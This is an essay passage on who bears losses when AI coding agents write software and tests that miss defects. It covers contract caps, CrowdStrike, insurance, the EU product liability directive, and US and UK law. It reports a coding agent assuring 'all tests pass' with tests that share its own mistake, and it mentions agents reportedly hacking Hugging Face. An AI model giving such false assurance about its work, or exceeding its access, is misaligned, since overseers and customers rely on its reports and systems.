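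The Code does let a court refuse to enforce a clause that is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair in the circumstances. It presumes that excluding consequential damages is unconscionable for personal injury from consumer goods, but not for commercial loss. One of the two running cases involves that kind of injury, and the other involves commercial loss.

### Why courts send financial losses back to the contract

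The economic-loss rule usually prevents the shops from avoiding the cap by suing in negligence. Tort law applies when a product injures someone or damages other property. If the product only fails to work and costs the customer money, courts leave the remedy to the contract, because the customer has lost what the contract was supposed to provide. Otherwise a customer could pay the lower price that comes with a cap and then sue as if the cap did not exist.

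The rule depends on what counts as property damage, which is hard to define for software. Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *Negligence* (2026) reports that a company sued in a Massachusetts court after a ransomware attack in which it lost all its stored data until it paid the ransom. The court treated the complete loss of data as property damage and let the negligence claims continue. The shops could not use that argument, because the double charges destroyed nothing. If the defect had erased their order records, they might have had a negligence claim for the same amount of money.

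Fraud is the main exception, since a customer who relied on a lie did not freely accept the risk. Many states also will not let a grossly negligent party rely on a cap or disclaimer, so a claimant who proves gross negligence, a much more serious failure of care than ordinary negligence, may recover the full loss. The exceptions vary from state to state. Morris James' *CCLD Bars Tort Claims Overlapping with Contract Claims under Economic Loss Doctrine* describes a Delaware dispute over industrial freezers in which the court barred the fraud claims because they overlapped with the contract claims, but allowed the negligence and gross negligence claims to proceed.

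### What suppliers of coding agents promise

The payment company's claim against its tool maker depends on similar terms. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, applies its consumer terms to people who use the agent on individual plans and has separate commercial terms for businesses. In the consumer terms, Anthropic asks users to acknowledge that large language models are "frontier technologies that are still improving in accuracy ...".

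Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, which apply to schools, make the customer responsible for judging whether an output suits its purpose and where a human should review it. They also state that nobody should rely on factual assertions in an output without checking them independently. Business terms that Anthropic (2024) issued had the same wording. A coding agent's message that "all tests pass and retries are covered" is a factual assertion in an output, so a customer on such terms has already agreed not to rely on it without an independent check.

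Anthropic's commercial terms set the usual financial limits. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, they cap liability at twelve months' fees and exclude consequential damages, including lost profits and lost data. The cap does not apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's liability to someone else. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* describes a mutual indemnity for intellectual-property claims in the version that took effect on 17 June 2025. That indemnity would help a customer whose generated code copied someone else's, but not one whose generated tests missed a defect.

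GitHub changed its terms in 2026. Its *Customer Terms* list new Generative AI Services Terms for its AI products, but keep an older document for businesses that bought its coding assistant, Copilot, directly before 5 March. ConductAtlas reads the older document as making the user responsible for what happens with Copilot's suggestions. ConductAtlas' *Third Party Claims Defense Applies to Copilot* (2026) quotes a clause that extends any defence against third-party claims in the customer's main agreement to those suggestions. In software contracts, such a defence normally covers claims of infringement, so it would not cover a shop's complaint about double charges.

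These terms leave the payment company with most of its loss. If it spends $40,000 a year on the agent and pays the shops $300,000, a cap of twelve months' fees limits its claim to $40,000, and it still has to show that the supplier broke a promise. The terms could also hurt the company in a negligence case, because a claimant's lawyer would point out that it had accepted a written warning to check the agent's output and would ask what checking it did.

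A supporter of private allocation would call this division sensible, because the customer knows whether the agent is writing a payment service or a digital birthday card and the supplier does not. That is a good reason for the supplier not to promise that every program will work. It is a weaker reason to disclaim the tests when the supplier advertises testing as a feature, because customers are then paying for the check as well as the code.

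### The CrowdStrike outage

The closest large case involves a conventional automated check. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs on customers' computers and frequently downloads files of patterns to help it recognise new attacks. Stempel (2025) reports in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* that one of these files crashed more than eight million Windows machines on 19 July 2024.

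CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the file passed. In February the company had introduced a new type of pattern whose definition listed 21 pieces of information that a pattern could examine, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. This did no harm at first, because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard accepts anything, so the software never tried to read the missing item.

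The tests also used wildcards in the 21st position. CrowdStrike ran manual tests, a fixed set of twelve automated test cases and a stress test, and then released several files without trouble. On 19 July a new pattern required a specific value there for the first time. A program called the Content Validator checked the file against the definition, which allowed 21 items, and approved it. Customers' machines crashed when they tried to read the 21st item, which was past the end of the list. Microsoft's certification programme could not have caught this file because it tested each version of Falcon with the files that existed at certification.

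This failure closely resembles the one in the duplicate-payment case, although it did not require AI. In both cases, the check shared the builder's mistake. The validator checked the file against an incorrect description of the software, and the agent's tests checked the payment service against a simulated bank that did not behave like a real one.

The missing precautions were ordinary. On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike developed a check on the number of inputs, and it had the check in use by 27 July. It also began testing every new pattern inside the program that reads it, and releasing files to small groups of machines before larger ones. American courts generally don't admit later repairs as proof of negligence, but if the defendant denies that a precaution was feasible, a claimant can use them to show that it was.

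### Delta's attempt to get past its contract

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. It puts the cost at $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, partly offset by $50 million saved on fuel. Its June 2022 contract with CrowdStrike limited liability and excluded indirect and consequential damages, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* (2025). Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024 for breach of contract, but also for gross negligence, computer trespass, fraud and product liability, among other claims (Delta Air Lines, 2024). A contract claim alone would probably have limited Delta to the capped amount.

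On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed part of the case to continue. The judge held that Delta had alleged enough to state a claim for gross negligence, including that CrowdStrike would have found the error by trying the update on a single computer. The trespass claim also survived, because Delta said it had opted out of automatic updates and received this one anyway. Stempel reports that the judge also allowed a narrowed fraud claim over an alleged promise not to introduce an unauthorised "back door" into Delta's computers. Delta had already withdrawn its product-liability claim.

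The judge was less receptive to Delta's attack on the economic-loss rule. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025) quotes her description of the two companies as "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have contracted out of the rule. This is the argument for letting companies allocate responsibility privately. It seems slightly at odds with the claims that survived, but the most likely explanation is that the rule does not protect a defendant who broke a duty that exists apart from the contract, such as the duty not to enter someone's computer without permission.

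None of this establishes that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. At that stage a Georgia court assumes the claimant's allegations are true and dismisses a claim only if no provable facts could support it. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects the contract to limit any damages to "single-digit millions of dollars", but the judge has not decided whether it does. In its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) said the two sides were still exchanging evidence.

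Georgia defines gross negligence as the absence of even slight care, so a poor check may protect a company almost as well as a good one. CrowdStrike can point to its test cases, stress test and validator. Delta has to persuade a court that sending the file to millions of machines without trying it on one was so reckless that those checks hardly matter. The payment company's sixty passing tests are decent evidence of slight care, even though they are weak evidence of reasonable care. Unless someone at the company knew the tests were worthless, the shops would probably not get past the cap by claiming gross negligence.

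CrowdStrike kept most of its customers, although supporters of private allocation often argue that a careless supplier will lose them. CRN reports that the company kept beating quarterly expectations, and Transportation Today notes that Delta still used Falcon when the ruling came out. Perhaps customers thought the product was worth the risk or found it too much trouble to replace.

CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) records outage-related expenses of $60.1 million in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the following year, after insurance. CrowdStrike's settlement offers to customers were not material, and its insurers are covering all of them. If Delta's figures are right, Delta alone lost more than twice what CrowdStrike spent over those two years.

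### What insurance pays for

A customer that can't recover its losses from its supplier may recover them from an insurer. United Airlines had cyber insurance when the CrowdStrike outage grounded its flights. *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that United puts its covered loss at $113.7 million. United had agreed to bear the first $50 million and says seven insurers paid their full limits. It therefore received tens of millions of dollars without proving that CrowdStrike was careless, while Delta was still gathering evidence. This is probably the best practical argument for relying on insurance.

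An eighth insurer, Homesite, refused to pay $5 million. Homesite alleges that United recovered some of its losses from third parties and then counted that money towards the $50 million it was supposed to bear itself (Romero, 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*). It also disputes payments to passengers that it considers goodwill gestures but United considers legally required. The two companies sued each other in July 2026, two years after the outage.

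Such disputes can last much longer. Southwest Airlines was still in litigation with an insurer over a 2016 computer failure when a court sided with the airline in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* (2026). A shop that has lost $20,000 would probably give up because, unlike an airline, it can't afford to wait.

Different policies would cover the two running cases. A cyber policy like United's pays for the policyholder's own losses when its business is interrupted, but some cyber policies cover only attacks or complete outages, and the payment service never stopped working. The payment company's liability to the shops would fall under technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers customers' financial losses from a faulty product or service. The dosing-app company would more naturally turn to general liability insurance,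 which covers bodily injury and property damage.

In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms that many American insurers use, introduced optional general liability exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and injuries such as defamation arising out of generative AI. If the dosing-app company's policy has this exclusion, its insurer will say that the injury arose out of an AI-written program. The company will answer that ordinary software caused the injury and that it doesn't matter who wrote the code. Either side could win, because American courts tend to read "arising out of" broadly but also resolve ambiguous exclusions against the insurer.

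Other insurers sell cover for AI errors. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered insurance that pays when an AI model performs below an agreed level, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling a policy, backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, for losses from underperforming AI. Such cover requires a measure of performance, and a suitable one is difficult to find in a case of false assurance. If the payment company and its insurer had used the share of tests passed as the measure, the agent would have scored 100% on the day of the release.

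### People who did not agree to the terms

Contracts bind only the parties to them, and the outage affected many people who had no agreement with CrowdStrike. Airline passengers sued the company for negligence and public nuisance, but a federal court dismissed the case in June 2025. According to CrowdStrike's announcement (2025), the court found that the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services, even when the defendant is not an airline. The Fifth Circuit (2026) affirmed the dismissal without giving reasons. Neither decision settles whether people outside a software contract can sue in other industries.

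The passengers did have contracts with their airlines. Caulder (2026) reports in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* that a federal judge allowed Delta's customers to revive some of their claims against it. If they win, Delta will bear their losses under its contract with them, and it will try to recover its own losses from CrowdStrike under another contract. Each step works only if the contract allows it and the company can pay.

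In the duplicate-payment case the first step works well. A shopper who notices the second $80 can ask the shop for a refund or dispute the charge with the bank that issued the card. American law gives cardholders a right to dispute billing errors, and the card networks' rules let the bank reverse a duplicate payment. The shop had no right to the second $80, so it loses nothing by returning it. It does lose dispute fees, staff time and customers who don't come back, and the payment company's terms will probably leave it with most of these losses. Private allocation, with some help from statute, therefore works tolerably for shoppers who check their statements and less well for shops.

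Whether that is fair to the shops depends on how much choice they had. Delta could have negotiated with CrowdStrike, but a florist who signs up on a website can only accept the terms or leave, and may find similar caps everywhere else. English law takes some account of this. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that limits its liability in its standard terms may have to show that the limit is reasonable.

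The computer company ICL failed to defend a £100,000 cap on its liability in a case that reached the Court of Appeal in 1996. A fault in its software had overstated the number of people who would pay a local tax in St Albans, so the council set the tax too low and lost well over that amount. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable, partly because ICL was in the stronger bargaining position and had £50 million of insurance, and the appeal judges agreed. A small shop could make the same argument in England, but it would probably lose in most American courts, where commercial caps are much harder to overturn.

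The arguments for private allocation hardly apply to the user of the dosing app. Someone downloading an app can't estimate the chance that it drops a decimal point, negotiate the terms or sensibly accept a week in hospital in return for a lower price. English law does not let a business exclude liability for personal injury caused by its negligence, and American courts are reluctant to enforce such terms against consumers. Health insurance may pay for the treatment, but the user could still lose wages and suffer lasting harm.

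The user can recover from the company only what it can pay. A small developer may have almost nothing if its insurer successfully relies on an AI exclusion, and its own claim against the tool maker is capped at a year's fees. That cap does not bind the user, who never agreed to it, so the user can try to sue the tool maker directly. Where product liability is mandatory, no contract can take that claim away.

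## The case for holding the makers of AI tools liable

If the company that sold the dosing app has no money left, the injured user will look for someone else to sue, most obviously the tool maker, whose coding agent wrote both the app and the tests that missed the dropped decimal point. Some people would hold the tool maker liable even if the app company could pay, because they think the tool maker is better able to prevent such defects and to absorb the cost of those it doesn't prevent.

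A tool maker can measure how often its agent misses faults. It can run the agent on thousands of programs with known faults, as Egashira and colleagues did on a smaller scale, and count how many the agent's tests catch. A customer sees only its own projects and may not learn about a missed fault until someone complains.

The tool maker can also improve the tests for every customer at once. Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests catch more faults when the model writes them in a fresh conversation. The tool maker could make this the default in a single update, so that thousands of customers would not each have to read the paper and reorganise their testing.

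Tool makers can also spread the cost of injuries across their customers. Suppose missed defects cause $20 million of injuries a year and the tool has a million paying customers. The tool maker could cover the injuries by adding $20 to each annual subscription, while a single large claim might ruin a small app developer. Justice Roger Traynor made this argument in *Escola v. Coca-Cola*, a 1944 California case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand. He wrote that manufacturers can anticipate some hazards that the public can't, and that they can insure against the injuries and pass on the cost in their prices.

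A tool maker that knows how often its agent misses faults may still not know how much each missed fault will cost. If every customer pays the extra $20, those with low-risk projects subsidise those building insulin apps. The tool maker could charge more for medical work, but it would first have to find out which customers are doing it.

### What would make a testing tool defective

The user has no contract with the tool maker. Product liability does not require one, but it does require a defect. American courts usually distinguish manufacturing, design and warning defects, following the definitions in a 1998 restatement of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics.

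A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the manufacturer was. The usual example is one cracked bottle in a batch of good ones. Ordinary software rarely has such defects because every copy is the same, but an AI agent can respond differently to the same request. If it tests ".5" in nine runs but not in the tenth, the user's lawyer could compare the tenth run to the cracked bottle. The tool maker would answer that it designed a model whose output varies, and that the design did not require that test.

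The tool maker would probably win that argument unless something had interfered with the model's normal operation. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration on some of its servers had made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions and obvious syntax errors into code. A claimant whose test suite came from a misconfigured server would have a much better case.

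A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. For example, an agent could write tests in a separate session given only the specification, and an AI reviewer could list the requirements it did not check. This standard is close to negligence because the court weighs the precaution against its cost. The claimant must also show that the alternative would have prevented the injury, and the tool maker can point out that tests from a fresh conversation still missed three in four faults.

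Some states instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. This standard works well for exploding bottles but is less useful here, because few consumers have any expectation about how many faults an agent's tests will catch.

A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced the risk. Tool makers already tell customers in their terms to check the output. A claimant could argue that a useful warning would appear beside the sixty green ticks and state that the same agent wrote the code and the tests. The claimant would also have to persuade the court that the engineer would have acted on it. The warning would not reach the app's user, who sees neither the terms nor the ticks.

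VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, argue that the AI companies that warn most honestly also create the most evidence that harm was foreseeable, which can be used against them. The companies will answer that they spoke openly about the dangers and worked to reduce them. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to press for less candour. If a tool maker stopped publishing its agent's miss rate to avoid lawsuits, its customers would find it harder to decide how much checking to do themselves.

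### The new EU directive

European law has one test for all defects. Under the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called Directive 2024/2853, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it imposes strict liability.

The directive defines software as a product, whether customers download it, use it through the cloud or subscribe to it as a service, so both the dosing app and the coding agent are products. It treats a developer of AI systems as a manufacturer. It does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, or information, which includes the contents of an e-book and "the mere source code of software".

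A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or sells it under their own name. The app company therefore counts as the manufacturer of the app, even though an agent wrote all of it. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer agreed to its integration and the component made the product defective. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, as many tool makers are, the injured person can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can then seek contributions from the others.

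The directive limits compensation to certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally.

If one of these occurs, the claimant can recover the financial losses that result, such as lost wages after an injury. Financial loss alone does not give rise to a claim. The rules on professional use differ slightly for property and data. A florist who uses one laptop at home and in the shop could claim if defective software destroyed the laptop, but not if it erased files used for both personal and work purposes.

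### Proving a defect, and defending against the claim

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The defendant may have to compile new documents and present them in an understandable form. For the dosing app, this could include the tests, the agent's logs and any record of who read them. The rule applies only to defendants, so a user who sues the app company alone can't use it to obtain the tool maker's figures on missed faults.

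The directive requires the court to presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose what it should, if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. An app that shows 5 when someone types ".5" seems to be an obvious malfunction, and the user's lawyer could demonstrate it in court on a phone. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such defects.

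A further presumption covers technically complex cases. If proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that in practice they may reverse the burden of proof for makers of complex products. The app's user hardly needs the presumption for complex cases. It matters more in a claim against the tool maker, where someone has to explain why an AI agent left out a test.

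The defences don't include having tested the product carefully. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release, but not if the cause was software that it still controlled. It can also rely on the development-risk defence, by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The court considers the most advanced knowledge available, so it doesn't matter what the company happened to know. One test with ".5" would have exposed the app's defect, which makes the defence hopeless in this case. (Compliance with legal requirements is a defence only if the requirements themselves caused the defect.)

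Under the directive, a company whose defective product contributed to the damage can't reduce its liability to the user by blaming another company or any other third party. The user's own fault can reduce that liability, so the app company would point out that the wrong number was on the screen. The user would answer that foreseeable use includes some lapses of concentration. Contract terms don't affect the user's claim, but they can affect how the companies divide the compensation between them afterwards.

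### When the directive applies, and where

The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the directive to cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, instead of after 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless the maker substantially modifies them, and a software update can be a substantial modification. Courts may therefore have to decide whether replacing the model in an existing coding agent creates a new product.

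Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and at least four of the 27 have passed the necessary legislation. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so, with drafts in another twelve states and no known public progress in five. Germany also passed its law in a parliamentary vote on 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and it applies from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Sweden will be late, as the bill a parliamentary committee backed in November would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

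A patient in a state that has missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law can't enforce it directly against a private company. The national court has to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as it can, but that may not be enough if the existing law covers only physical goods.

EU member states are supposed to adopt the same rules, with a few exceptions. One lets them drop the development-risk defence, as Finland's draft does. Other differences may not be permissible. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland and Sweden omitted "excessive" from the presumption for complex cases, which could make the presumption easier to use. Inside Privacy reports that the German and Slovak drafts left out a rule that lets small makers of software components agree with their customers that they won't have to contribute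 to compensation. Germany's government considered the rule unnecessary because German contract law already allows such agreements.

### Whether a testing tool is a component

The app's user has a good claim against the app company under these rules, but a much less certain one against the tool maker. The directive defines a component as an item "integrated into, or inter-connected with" a product. On an ordinary reading, a coding agent that writes or runs tests only during development isn't a component of the app, because the company doesn't ship it with the app, and the app would work the same way if the agent disappeared after release.

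If the app instead consulted an AI model before showing each dose, the model would be a related service, meaning a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions. The directive counts related services as components, so the model's supplier would be much more exposed to liability in this role than in the earlier one, even if the model overlooked the same tenfold error in both.

The user could try two other arguments. One is that the code itself is the component, since the agent wrote it, it is in the app, and it dropped the decimal point. The tool maker would reply that the app company produced the code with a rented tool, just as a carpenter makes a chair with a rented saw. It would add that an agent delivers source code, which the directive treats as information. Both replies have some force, but the comparison with a saw gets weaker as agents make more of the design decisions,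 such as how to handle a decimal point.

Even if a court accepted that the code was a component, the tool maker would have a defence if the defect came from the product's design or from the app company's instructions. In the dosing-app case, nobody told the agent to ignore a leading decimal point, so the defence would probably fail. It would succeed if the agent had followed a specification in which the app company gave the wrong dosing formula.

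The other argument treats the testing tool as the defective product. The injured person doesn't have to be its user. Under the directive, where a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", as with a smoke alarm (the directive's example), courts must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. A tool that its maker sells for finding dangerous faults in medical software seems closer to that example than a general coding agent that also writes tests. In either case, the injured person would have to show that the tool fell below the safety the public is entitled to expect, and that the missed fault caused the injury even though the app company decided to release the app.

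No court has ruled on either argument. The argument about the code seems better suited to a coding agent, and the smoke-alarm argument to a dedicated testing tool. If one supplier's agent wrote the app and another's wrote the tests, only the smoke-alarm argument would apply to the second supplier.

### The double charge and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and most of the shops are companies. A florist who trades without a company is a natural person, but the directive does not cover purely financial losses such as bank fees, staff time and lost customers. The shoppers' claims fail for the same reason, because a second charge of $80 injured nobody and damaged no property or private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same limit for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. They will be liable for harm to people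 even if they are not at fault, but not for lost money. *Agents IA* also notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes.

Another proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have helped some of the shops. It would have applied to claims based on fault, by businesses as well as individuals, for any loss that national law compensates. A claimant would still have had to prove carelessness, but if the carelessness was reasonably likely to have influenced an AI system's output, the court could in some cases have presumed that it did.

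The shops could have used this against the tool maker, but they would have had to show that the maker had designed its agent carelessly. The court might then have presumed that the poor design produced the faulty test. The result would still have varied by country, because French law compensates purely financial loss much more readily than German law.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Several members of the European Parliament want it back, especially after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that socialists and greens called for a new liability act in an October debate. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk". Arba Kokalari,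 a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

The AI Act mainly sets rules for companies and lets regulators fine them, but a fine does not compensate a shop that has been harmed. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir (2026) that some members see gaps in the protection of people and businesses when AI companies' experiments cause harm.

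### Britain's limit to tangible goods

In England the app's user would be in a weaker position than a patient in Germany. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which introduced strict liability for defective products, defines a product as goods or electricity. Sir Iain Glidewell, one of the appeal judges in the St Albans tax case, remarked that a disk carrying a defective program counts as goods but the program alone does not. Lawyers commonly draw the same distinction under the 1987 Act, though the case was not about that Act.

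A patient could therefore sue an insulin pump's manufacturer over a faulty built-in dose calculator without proving carelessness, but would lose that right if they had downloaded the same calculator to a phone. In either case, the patient could not easily bring a strict-liability claim against the supplier of a cloud-based coding agent. It is hard to see why the means of delivery should matter to someone who has injected ten times too much insulin. The Law Commission's review of the Act will consider digital products and AI.

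The difference may soon appear within the United Kingdom. According to Faegre Drinker, Northern Ireland will implement the EU directive because of commitments connected with the Belfast Agreement, though it had made no significant progress by June 2026. Once the directive is in force there, a patient in Belfast could bring a strict-liability claim over a downloaded app when a patient in Liverpool could not.

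### American courts and Congress

American courts have no single rule on whether software is a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product-liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a book about wild mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do might be one. In 2020 another federal appeals court considered an algorithm that helped New Jersey judges decide whom to release before trial. It held that the algorithm was not a product under that state's law because it was neither a physical object nor distributed commercially the way physical objects are.

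The best-known decision in the other direction concerned Character.AI, a chatbot app. A mother in Florida sued its maker after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed her product-liability claims to continue. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the decision. VandeHei and Allen see a wider trend towards treating chatbots as products.

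Judge Conway's distinction would help the dosing app's user, whose claim concerns a broken function, but how it applies to AI that checks software is less clear. A test looks like part of a product because it either works or doesn't, while a reviewer's comment that a change "looks safe" is closer to advice in a mushroom book. A tool maker might have a better defence if its tool wrote a reassuring paragraph than if it wrote a faulty test, although both could lead an engineer to release the same defect.

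A user suing the tool maker would also have to overcome the rule on component suppliers. Under the American Law Institute's restatement, a component supplier is generally liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into a product's design and that integration made the product defective. A supplier that only sells steel or computer chips has not participated in this way. An agent that chose the app's structure, wrote it and tested it seems to have done more. The tool maker would argue that its customer directed all that work, and the outcome might depend on how detailed the customer's instructions were.

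The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the first of these issues by classifying AI systems as products under federal law. People harmed by an AI system could sue its developer for defective design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A company that deploys the system could be liable as a developer in some cases, such as when it substantially modifies the system. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

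Later proposals respond to rogue agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push at a hearing on 30 September 2026 for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) called Hawley's bill "upcoming", and by the evening of 1 October he and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced it, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). The bill covers developers and operators of agents involved in hacking incidents, so it would not apply when an agent merely wrote a poor test.

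Two other drafts could matter more. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat released a draft on 7 October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The Senate draft could leave claimants better or worse off, depending on whether the override covers ordinary state tort claims. All of these were still proposals in October.

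### What tool makers say in reply

Tool makers argue that they can't foresee what customers will do with a general-purpose agent. That is a good reason not to automatically hold a company liable when someone uses its poetry-writing model to design a bridge. The argument is less persuasive when the company advertises an agent that writes and tests software. The company may not know that a particular customer is building an insulin calculator, but it knows that customers build medical and financial software and rely on the tests when deciding what to release.

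A second reply is that customers choose how much to rely on the tool. The app company could have asked a pharmacist to read the tests, and the tool maker could not delay the release. That is a strong reason for the app company to pay most of the damages if both companies can pay. But it doesn't justify leaving the user uncompensated if the app company is insolvent, because the user did not choose the testing arrangements and could not have known about them.

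The objection that liability will deter companies from making useful tools is the hardest to assess. American makers of light aircraft shipped about 18,000 planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and they blamed much of the decline on lawsuits. Congress then barred most claims over accidents involving small planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production of its small piston aircraft. Other causes, including recession and a large stock of used planes, probably contributed to the decline, so liability's share of it is hard to determine.

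The cost of liability has begun to appear in Europe too. Jones Day reports that insurers are already factoring the new directive into premiums and tightening their conditions. A large AI company can absorb these changes more easily than a start-up whose specialised testing tool may be better.

Liability also carries a risk specific to tools that check other software. If a tool maker is liable for a test that misses a defect but not for failing to offer tests, its cheapest response may be to remove the testing feature, leaving customers with fewer tests, or to stop describing it as a safety check. Also making the tool maker liable for defective code would weaken this incentive, because better tests would reduce the number of claims it had to pay.

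## The case for holding auditors and certifiers responsible

An outside auditor sells only the check, so it cannot argue, as the maker of a coding agent can, that its product does many things besides testing. The payment company already knows how its engineers tested the service, and it pays an auditor because shops trust an outsider's opinion more than the company's own. Supporters of certifier liability argue that an auditor who is paid because others trust its opinion should compensate them for losses caused by its careless work.

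People who rely on an audit can also do little to protect themselves. A shop, for example, can see the auditor's conclusion but not whether anyone ran a test. And the auditor may still have money or insurance to compensate people who were harmed when the company it approved has neither.

Arguments against holding an auditor responsible include that it did not create the defect, that its fee may be tiny compared with the losses, and that a company can send one report to any number of readers. Courts have been deciding for a century which of those readers can sue.

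### Who can sue over a careless report

Many American states allow claims for negligent misrepresentation as an exception to the economic-loss rule. This lets a reader of an audit who lost only money sue the auditor without a contract between them, but only if the auditor owed that reader a duty of care. Two decisions by Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court still shape the argument about when auditors owe that duty.

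In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), a bean seller hired public weighers and asked them to send the buyer a copy of their certificate. The buyer paid for the certified weight, which was too high. Cardozo held the weighers liable to the buyer because the whole purpose of the weighing was to guide the buyer's payment.

*Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) concerned a less definite group of readers. The accountants Touche, Niven gave Fred Stern, a rubber importing company, 32 signed copies of its 1923 balance sheet. They knew Stern would show the copies to lenders and others, but not which ones. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1 million, but Stern was insolvent, and someone at the company had added about $700,000 of fictitious sales to its books. Ultramares lent Stern money because of the balance sheet and lost it when Stern collapsed.

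Cardozo rejected the negligence claim because he feared that a moment's carelessness could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he sent the fraud claim back for a new trial. The accountants had stated as a fact that the balance sheet matched the books. If they did not genuinely believe it, a jury could find fraud, and auditors can be liable for fraud even to readers they did not know about.

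Section 552 of the American Law Institute's Second Restatement of Torts, which many states follow, protects more readers than *Ultramares* does. A business that carelessly supplies false information is liable for the financial loss of someone who justifiably relied on that information, on two conditions. The reader must belong to a limited group that the supplier intended to guide, or knew its client intended to guide. The loss must also come from a transaction that the supplier knew the information would influence, or a similar one. An auditor who knows that a client will show a report to banks can therefore owe a duty to a bank it has never heard of, but not to someone who later buys the client's shares.

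New York still requires more. Since 1985, its courts have required that the auditor knew a particular reader would rely on the report for a particular purpose, and that the auditor did something that linked it to that reader. In 1983, New Jersey began letting any foreseeable business reader sue if the audited company had supplied the report for a proper purpose, but its legislature ended that rule in 1995.

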